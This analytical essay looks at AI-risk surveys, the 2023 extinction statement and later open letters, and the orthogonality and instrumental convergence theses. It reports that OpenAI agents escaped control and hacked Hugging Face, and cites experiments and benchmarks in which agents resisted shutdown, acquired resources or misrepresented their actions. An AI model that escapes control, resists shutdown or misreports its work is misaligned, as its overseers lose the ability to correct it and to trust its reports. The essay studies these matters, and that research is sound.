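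For ten people and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent opinions. Someone who has heard ten people name similar dates may feel she has ten pieces of evidence when she has little more than one. Asking these ten people reduces the typical error by 9 percent compared with asking one person, while ten independent opinions would reduce it by 68 percent.

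At a correlation of 0.8, asking more people hardly helps. The effective number approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows, so even a million people count as no more than 1.25 independent people. Weak correlation also matters in a large group. If the errors of 2,000 researchers had a correlation of only 0.05, the researchers would count as about 20 independent people.

Nobody knows the value of *r* for forecasts of AI risk, because calculating it would require knowing how wrong each forecast was. It can't be inferred from agreement alone, since forecasters may agree because they are all correct. The formula also applies only to how well a group's average estimates the truth. If the question is what researchers believe, each of 2,000 answers counts in full, however much the researchers copied from each other.

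Opinions that many people take from one source can still be sound. A reader of Clarke's article recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to pass some threshold. Few could explain why, beyond having heard it from smart people they trusted. Those the reader questioned further traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so the group had provided roughly one opinion. Hassabis was in a position to know, and about a year later he turned out to be right.

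### Did publication correct anyone?

Michael and colleagues hoped their results would make researchers' beliefs about each other more accurate. On AGI, those beliefs were already accurate on average. NLP researchers knew that the subject was controversial, and Michael and colleagues saw the survey as a way for them to "know that we know". That is a step towards common knowledge, but only among people who read the paper and expect their colleagues to have read it.

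Apparently nobody has measured whether publishing these surveys improved researchers' guesses about their colleagues' views. None of the surveys was repeated with the same people after publication. One reader of the results wrote on a forum that they had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously and more to believe in scaling. The results corrected that reader's beliefs about researchers' views, but this is only one person's account.

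Surveys of alignment researchers give some reason to doubt that publishing survey results corrects researchers' beliefs about their colleagues. By 2024, people in the field had been publishing surveys of one another for years, and they still misjudged their colleagues' timelines. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* likewise explains that people its organisers talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood. But the earlier surveys had mostly asked about other things, so this is weak evidence that publication fails to correct such beliefs.

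Repeating the NLP survey today wouldn't show whether the paper had corrected researchers' guesses about their colleagues' views on scaling. More accurate guesses might instead come from four years of watching large models improve and hearing colleagues react. A better test would show the results to a random half of respondents straight away, then ask everyone a month later what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. A reader of Clarke's article proposed a similar experiment on deference, which would ask people for a probability, show them an estimate from an expert or a layperson, and then ask again.

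Such experiments should also check whether researchers who learn what their colleagues think move their own estimates closer to the published figure. If they do, the next survey would contain less independent evidence, even though researchers would know more about each other's views. In a survey of 2,000 people, a rise in *r* from 0.05 to 0.1 would cut the effective number of opinions from about 20 to about 10.

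## The one-sentence statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as its examples. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by name, whereas the surveys had collected anonymous answers.

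The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led Meta's AI research at the time, did not sign. According to a later TIME profile of Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, the statement had more than 500 signatories.

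### What a signatory agrees to

The sentence is about priority, which depends on how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be and how much anyone can do about it. Signatories don't have to give a figure for any of these. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can sign because so many lives are at stake, and so can one who puts it at 50 percent. Another who puts it at 5 percent might refuse because she thinks nobody can usefully work on the problem yet. Readers therefore can't infer a probability of extinction from the list of names, or use the survey median of 5 percent to predict who would sign.

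The sentence also leaves open when the danger might arrive, how AI would cause it, and what governments or companies should do. It covers only extinction, whereas the survey questions also cover disempowerment.

The statement compares AI extinction risk with nuclear war only as a priority. Two dangers can both deserve to be priorities even if one is ten times as likely as the other, so signatories did not agree that the two risks are similar in size. But the Center for AI Safety described the risk itself as "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and the campaign group ControlAI tells visitors to its website that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war".

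David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who initiated the statement, went further in a 2026 essay titled *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. The title would place extinction risk above pandemics, which the statement lists alongside it.

### What brevity gains

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the center didn't want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". The center wanted people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies to be able to sign the same statement.

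Each claim added to a statement can reduce the number of people willing to sign it. Suppose that 1,000 researchers will sign a text only if they accept every claim in it, and that each claim is acceptable to 80 percent of them, independently of the others. A text with one claim would get 800 signatures, one with five would get 328, and one with ten would get 107. In reality, people who accept one claim about AI risk are more likely to accept the next, so the number of signatures would fall more slowly.

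Yet a much longer letter from the Future of Life Institute, published two months earlier, had attracted tens of thousands of names. It called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The totals aren't comparable, because anyone could sign that letter, while the center listed experts and public figures and verified each one. Still, they suggest that brevity affected who signed more than how many did. Roose notes that few people at the leading AI companies had signed the pause letter. A chief executive can hardly call for a halt to his own company's main project, but he can sign a sentence that requires nothing of him, though for the same reason his signature is worth little as a promise.

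The statement matters more as a public admission. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI had been taboo, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said in Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn* that many researchers had been "silently speaking among each other".

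The center first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The statement then reached the AI companies, where some employees signed it. This process came close to solving, in practice, the problem of the 36 worried researchers, each of whom would speak only if about 30 spoke at once. People who needed few others to join them agreed first, those who needed more could presumably learn who had already agreed, and the names were published together.

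Hendrycks also believed the statement corrected a mistake, telling Roose that even people in AI commonly thought there were only "a handful of doomers". There is little support for this in the survey of language researchers from a year earlier, where respondents predicted almost exactly how many colleagues thought an AI catastrophe plausible. He may still have been right, because the survey asked about a catastrophe less extreme than extinction. But if researchers already knew roughly how many colleagues were worried, the statement did more to make it safe to speak about the risk than to inform them.

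### Two texts that made demands

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023. Signatories called for at least six months without training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple.

Some experts thought the letter exaggerated the danger, while others accepted the danger but opposed the proposed pause, according to The Verge's *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*. Nine days after the letter was published, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it didn't want to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

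No pause followed the letter. Six months later Max Tegmark, who had organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

On 22 October 2025 the institute released a shorter statement with a larger demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, but this time the institute also recruited well beyond science. Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists supporters including Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Hardin names none of the three company heads who had signed in 2023.

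| Text | What signatories want | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | A six-month pause in training systems beyond GPT-4 | More than 30,000 |
| *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) | Global priority for reducing extinction risk, with no policy named | More than 350, later more than 500 |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | A prohibition until two conditions hold | 71,390 |

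Bannon's and Prince Harry's signatures may matter more to a politician than another professor's would, because they show that support for the demand isn't limited to one party. They aren't evidence about what AI will do. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes Bannon's presence as part of an attempt to reach Trump's supporters.

Signatories could interpret even a statement of about 30 words differently. Russell wrote that he was not supporting "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Others presumably meant the word "prohibition" literally. The institute also did not define how broad the consensus or how strong the public support had to be, so two signatories could disagree completely about when to lift the ban.

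At the same time, the institute released a poll of Americans in which 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark used the 5 percent figure to claim that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But people who want some regulation or have no opinion don't necessarily oppose superintelligence, so the 64 percent figure better measures support for the statement.

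### Why people signed the pause letter

Within weeks, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether a long text reveals more about its signatories than a short one. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

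Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. Another signatory hadn't read the whole text.

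They all believed that companies were developing AI too fast. Their reasons included misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Some hoped to alert regulators or the public. Others wanted to help the companies, which they saw as trapped by competition. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, though he added that nobody could know whether the companies would have gone faster without it.

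These people didn't require every claim to be acceptable, so the arithmetic about claims, which assumes they did, doesn't apply to them. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that he had weighed up the document, and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". If people sign because they agree with a text on balance, a long text can even gain signatures, because it contains more things to like. It can still lose anyone who finds one clause unacceptable, such as the head of a company that would have to pause.

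Few signatories of the pause letter were interviewed, and about three quarters of those approached didn't take part. People with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than people who simply agreed. But even if all the non-participants accepted every line of the letter, signing it would not reliably show fear of extinction. The one-sentence statement makes only one claim, so signing it is probably better evidence that a person accepts that claim. Nobody seems to have interviewed its signatories in the same way.

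### Public agreement and its reasons

Within four days of the statement's release, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults about it. Elsey and Moss (2023) report the results in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. After adjusting the sample to match the population, they estimated that 59 percent agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. When they asked about support instead of agreement, 58 percent supported it and 22 percent opposed it.

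Despite this agreement, most people worried little about AI from day to day. In June, some 68 percent worried about its negative effects only a little or not at all, down from 71 percent in April, before the statement and a month of news about Hinton's departure and Altman's appearance in the Senate. Whatever its effect on experts, the statement had hardly alarmed the public by June. Elsey and Moss calculated that a random respondent from June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than one from April, with ties split evenly. A figure of 50 percent would mean no change.

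The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15 percent, three times the researchers' figure for a broader outcome. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that offered verbal answers instead of a percentage, about 66 percent of respondents chose "not at all likely". Agreement with the one-sentence statement may be firmer than either answer, because agreeing doesn't require people to judge a probability.

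Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 31.2 percent who disagreed.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
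| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |

About 11 percent of the whole sample disagreed because they put other priorities first, and many of them objected to the comparison. One wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad", and others thought climate change was more urgent. Only about 7 percent of the sample (23.4 percent of the 31.2 percent who disagreed) disagreed because they thought AI wouldn't cause extinction.

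The comparison that gives the statement its force therefore also provoked the most common objection. Rethink Priorities points out that readers can take "alongside" to mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, that it is in roughly the same class, or that it belongs somewhere on the list. Someone who rejects the first claim might accept the third, and might support rules for AI while disagreeing with the statement. People who agree with the statement may also oppose any particular policy. A later survey at Harvard reused the ambiguous wording.

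Campaigners who want public pressure have drawn a gloomier conclusion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) says the statement appears to be the most successful attempt to draw attention to AI's gravest risks, but reports little sign that it raised public interest in regulation. Web search data, a crude measure, showed few people looking up "AI extinction". In a test of messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger without precedent. The very large audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 makes this conclusion look too pessimistic, though his warning came with a personal story that the 2023 statement lacked.

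### Did the statement help anyone coordinate?

At least one government, the UK's, cited the statement. But the discussion paper for its 2023 summit listed the statement beside Hinton's and Bengio's own warnings, so the passage would have changed little without it.

Officials were also considering AI policy before the statement appeared on 30 May. Earlier that month, according to Roose, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden, Altman called for regulation in testimony to the Senate, and OpenAI proposed an international safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The statement may have helped officials justify what they were already considering, but it can't have started the process.

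The company heads kept competing for three years afterwards, which counts against the idea that they had begun to coordinate. Two signatories, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, were co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although the center's newsletter had warned that a new Musk venture would intensify competition. Nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds at which their models would require caution, then moved those thresholds under competitive pressure, according to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times.

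*Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, is better evidence for coordination. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. At least seven of the 20 most prominently listed signatories had also signed the 2023 statement, including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Meta's chief scientist signed too, although Meta's leaders had not signed the earlier statement. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder and 2023 signatory, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate.

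Those seven people may have been worried all along. If so, the same concern led them to sign both texts, and the first signature didn't cause the second. Still, the second text was plausibly easier to sign because so many people had already admitted the danger in public.

In September 2026 the companies made commitments that required them to give something up. On the 12th, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems on the same terms as employees, as LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reports. Altman made the same promise that day. He also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing to 2027, citing safety, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). He suggested that a joint plan might follow in an interview with Oreskovic (2026) for *OpenAI's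 Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. Musk agreed with Amodei but made no explicit commitment, and Hassabis said that the details needed work.

Amodei gave two reasons for his new caution in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. One was AI's growing ability to improve itself. The other was that OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Coxon, too, thought the hack had made agreements between American companies more viable. Neither man credited a statement. The 2023 signatures may have helped Altman match a rival's pledge within hours, since both had long accepted its premise in public, but there is no evidence that the signatures had this effect.

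The 2025 statement has a similar record. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, treats the 2025 signatures as a sign of growing political momentum. Sobel's bill came too early to be a response to the outcry over Coxon's resignation, which makes it more plausible that campaigners influenced it. But it came after the Hugging Face hack, and ControlAI had been lobbying legislators with its own draft bill.

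President Trump's reaction shows how little a broad list of signatories can influence a government with other plans. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reports that he floated further controls on AI in July, after the hack and the employees' petition. But by late September he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

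### Respectable concern or useful publicity

In the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center wrote that it hoped to bring extinction further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming extreme. Krueger calls 2023 a "watershed moment", though he also told the Canadian committee that the world still isn't taking the necessary steps. He describes the earlier taboo from experience, but he has an obvious interest in the success of a statement he initiated. ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation had made the subject easier to raise before the statement came out.

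Critics suspected that the statement served AI companies. A blogger at Pixel Envy called it self-serving as soon as it appeared and noted that Altman seemed to welcome regulation mainly when he could help write it. Warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power, and a licensing system of the kind Altman favoured could burden small rivals more than OpenAI.

The statement includes no call for licences. Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and had no reason to flatter it, wrote that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone it down in public. This is good evidence that many signatories meant what they signed. Even sincere signatories may have gained from signing, though, because a company that warns of a danger can look like the right one to manage it.

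Babuschkin, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who all signed the 2023 sentence with Amodei, now make that complaint. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in late 2026 as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, they accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees while it races to build the technology it warns about. Babuschkin now runs an AI company, so rivalry may be part of his motive. But the split also shows that signatories could agree on the 2023 sentence and still disagree about whether a careful company should build the technology first or no company should build it.

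Another objection is that extinction crowds out harms that AI already causes. Critics quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* listed biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the use of natural resources. Hendrycks had asked in the press release for action on both present and future dangers, but attention can shift regardless of what the organisers want. There is little sign that it did among researchers, few of whom named existential risk as their greatest worry in the University College London survey a year later. An experiment on the public likewise found that warnings of extinction didn't reduce concern about present harms. Neither study measured how ministers and legislative staff divide their time, and they can work on only a few AI bills at once.

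## Orthogonality and instrumental convergence as named theses

The one-sentence statement gives no reason to think that AI could cause extinction. People who ask for a reason often hear about two named theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have goals people would approve of. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for much the same means. If both are true, an AI system could become dangerous without anyone giving it a dangerous goal.

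### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

The idea of instrumental convergence predates the term. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He also discussed exceptions, such as systems that would want to change their own goals.

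Bostrom gave both theses their present names in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, "in principle", have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, not wisdom. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as an agent that strongly wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. He added in a footnote that although most combinations are logically possible, they may not be easy to build.

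Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that having certain things would make an agent more likely to succeed across many different final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called these things "convergent" and listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, and gaining better technology and more resources.

Bostrom granted that the word "drive" was "short and evocative", but disliked it because he thought it suggested an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals, but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

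His wording varied in strength, however. He wrote in the formal statement of the convergence thesis that "many" intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means. In the sentence that introduces it, he wrote that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to do so, and in the abstract, that agents with a wide range of goals "will". Someone who cites the thesis by name could mean any of these versions.

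### Citing a premise by its name

A name lets people use a premise without arguing for it again. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a widely read case for taking AI risk seriously, calls Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis the "core intuition" behind concerns about AI systems seeking power. It states the thesis in one sentence and then gives examples.

Readers who know the instrumental convergence thesis only by name miss Bostrom's qualifications. He wrote, for instance, that an agent without cheap technology may find accumulating resources wasteful, and that an agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it.

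People also use the name "instrumental convergence" as an explanation. In experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, AI agents in adversarial settings have resisted deactivation or misrepresented what they were doing. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes such behaviour to instrumental convergence rather than a survival instinct. That may be right, but applying the name doesn't show that it is. A model trained on many stories about machines resisting shutdown might act the same way without working out that survival would help it reach a goal.

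### Müller and Cannon against Häggström

Naming a premise also makes it easier to attack. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduced the argument for existential risk to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which they shortened to "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals".

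They accepted both premises but argued that "intelligence" means something different in each. A superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it in his later book, greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain. Those domains should include thinking about ethics, so a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. The orthogonality thesis is about the narrower skill of finding ways to reach whatever goal one already has.

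Müller and Cannon imagined a vastly improved Go-playing program. People who warn about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not to realise that killing all humans would be bad. Müller and Cannon found it arbitrary to limit the program's insight in this way.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied two months later in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He distinguished being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. The Go-playing program could ask whether killing everyone would be bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the answer is no. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would likewise judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result, and would usually keep the goal it had.

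Häggström conceded that this reply fails if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three hold but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

The exchange identified a crux, which was whether moral knowledge would change what a superintelligence wants. Philosophers have argued about versions of that question since Hume, so a quick answer is unlikely. But the two sides found the crux quickly because they were discussing the same sentence of Bostrom's. Müller and Cannon thanked Häggström for comments on a draft, and he thanked Müller in his reply. Cannon also posted *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, and asked readers to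 look for mistakes in the paper.

### From possible to likely

Even if Häggström is right, the orthogonality thesis shows only that an intelligent machine could have terrible goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people use the thesis as though it showed that such goals were likely. The post calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone relies on a strong claim in ordinary discussion but defends only a weaker one when a critic objects.

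The post partly blames the name. To many people with statistical training, "orthogonal" means "uncorrelated", which would make a superintelligence's goals effectively random. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong summarises Bostrom's thesis as saying that goals and intelligence are "independent of each other", then defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. A reader could easily take his arguments for the narrower claim as support for independence.

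In an informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 people thought the orthogonality thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose an option about what is theoretically possible. The polls are too small to show how common the strong reading is, and a comment on the second poll may have influenced the votes. But they suggest that people who know the thesis by name disagree about what it claims.

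The convergence thesis has the same problem. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* goes directly from the claim that a few goals are useful for achieving almost any other to the conclusion that "all advanced AIs will pursue" them. Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* why this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. He too calls the move a motte-and-bailey.

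Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds another step and names each claim separately. The table shows how the claims differ, using his example of money.

| Claim | What it says about AI | The same claim about people and money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals | Money helps with many goals |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things | Most people work for pay |
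| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded | Most people would rob banks or seek to rule the world |

Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, while several recent authors state the instrumental convergence thesis as Goal Realization. He says he wouldn't rob a bank for the money even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

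The comparison helps only if AI systems will also have such values, which the two sides dispute. Thorstad points out that language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. Its answer shows that the model knew what was right, but is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do unsupervised.

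### What counting goals can show

Some researchers have tried, by counting possible goals, to prove that power-seeking is likely. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose any of three others. If its preferences are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the agent has a 75 percent chance of preferring to keep running. With 99 outcomes open to a running agent, the chance would be 99 percent.

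In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind. In their model, if one choice leaves an agent with more options than another, most ways of rearranging the agent's rewards favour the choice with more options.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. A programmer replaces the single shutdown outcome with nine harmless ones, such as counting nine different flocks of sheep, all in a place the agent can never leave once it has entered. Nine of the 12 outcomes are in Dreamland, so an agent with random preferences has a 75 percent chance of choosing to go there. If the counting argument works, AI developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a clever agent would treat nine kinds of sheep-counting as much like being switched off, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to its behaviour.

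Developers also don't choose goals at random. Thorstad notes that most rearrangements of his own values would favour some crime against an old lady, such as robbery or blackmail, over helping her across the street. This doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming a criminal. Training may still produce goals that nobody intended, but estimating how often this happens requires studying training methods, not counting possible goals.

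Gallow assumed random desires for the sake of argument and still found less convergence than Bostrom claimed. An agent with random desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He concluded that the biases he did find "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

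Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to the sceptics by partly defending the claim that power is useful for most goals. He says the claim may not predict much, however, because it is often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The argument then depends heavily on whether any AI system will be in that position, which can't be determined from either thesis.

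The critics disagree about where the thesis fails. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals, but a bias towards preserving desires is one of the few parts of Bostrom's list that Gallow supports. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. All three papers appeared in *Philosophical Studies*.

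People worried about AI risk supported some of this criticism. Gallow wrote his paper during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety and posted a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?* to get feedback. Having a name probably helped the claim attract so many papers, but interest in AI grew enormously over the same years and would have attracted philosophers anyway.

### Tests of AI models built around the name

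Researchers have also designed tests of AI models around the convergence thesis. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) introduces a benchmark for "instrumentally convergent" behaviours, such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. AI agents work in a computer terminal on realistic tasks that do little to push them towards misbehaviour. The researchers varied eight conditions, including whether anyone was monitoring the agent, how much was at stake, how useful the forbidden behaviour would be and whether the agent could finish the task honestly.

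Models sometimes broke instructions for instrumental reasons, but this was relatively rare and didn't necessarily mean they were planning against human interests. This supports a weak form of Goal Pursuit, at least for current models. Varying how useful the behaviour is makes the test more informative than counting bad acts, because an agent that breaks a rule only when it helps with its task is probably treating the act as a means. An agent that breaks the rule regardless may be copying something it has read.

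*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses one language model to score the responses of another, OLMo-3, from 0 to 1 for how clearly each shows instrumental convergence. The scoring instructions define the term as unintended intermediate goals that serve an assigned goal, and the examples include deception, which isn't on Bostrom's list. This treats convergence as a property of a single response, although the thesis is about what many different agents would have in common. A high score may well indicate bad behaviour, but to show convergence, researchers would have to give agents many different final goals and find them using the same means.

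Neither benchmark can test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because bending a rule to finish a task does not show that an agent would disempower humanity. The name covers both behaviors, so readers could easily mistake a news story about rule-bending for evidence that an agent would disempower humanity.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

People who find the arguments convincing may naturally suspect that sceptics haven't heard them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking AI experts how well they knew the terms. He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the fellowship in Cambridge where he was working. He received 111 responses, about 10 percent.

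About 66 percent of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. These percentages fit a total of 86 people better than 111, probably because some of the 111 didn't finish. The safety researchers' average answers are all consistent with a group of exactly seven people, most of whom came from one fellowship.

Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning concepts and four AI safety concepts on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows the safety concepts, with the middle column calculated from the other two. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is the idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

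| Concept | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know a little | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Twenty-one percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it, and people are likely to repeat that claim. At least 37 percent knew a little about it, and others had heard only the name. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with some standard machine-learning terms. For example, 41 percent had never heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, or had heard only the name.

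Field also asked how much respondents agreed with nine statements, and describes two opposing viewpoints. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

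Field found these clusters by looking at which answers went together, not by sorting people into two groups. Respondents' average answers were near the middle of the scale on both whether AI systems will be mere tools and whether people overstate the risks, so many respondents may belong to neither camp.

People who knew the terms were less sceptical of AI risk. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought future AI systems would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Familiarity correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it, and that communication should begin with the concepts.

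### Would teaching the terms raise concern?

A correlation of −0.23 is weak. Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers (0.23 squared), and with so few respondents the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly 0. Only about 23 respondents knew the term well or fairly well, so the 12-point gap over whether AI systems will be tools depends on two or three people.

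The few safety researchers could account for much of the correlation. They scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on whether risks are overstated. Suppose they also scored 2 points higher on familiarity, that they were 8 percent of the sample, and that the standard deviations were 1.2 for the risk question and 1.3 for familiarity. The difference between the two groups would then produce this correlation by itself:

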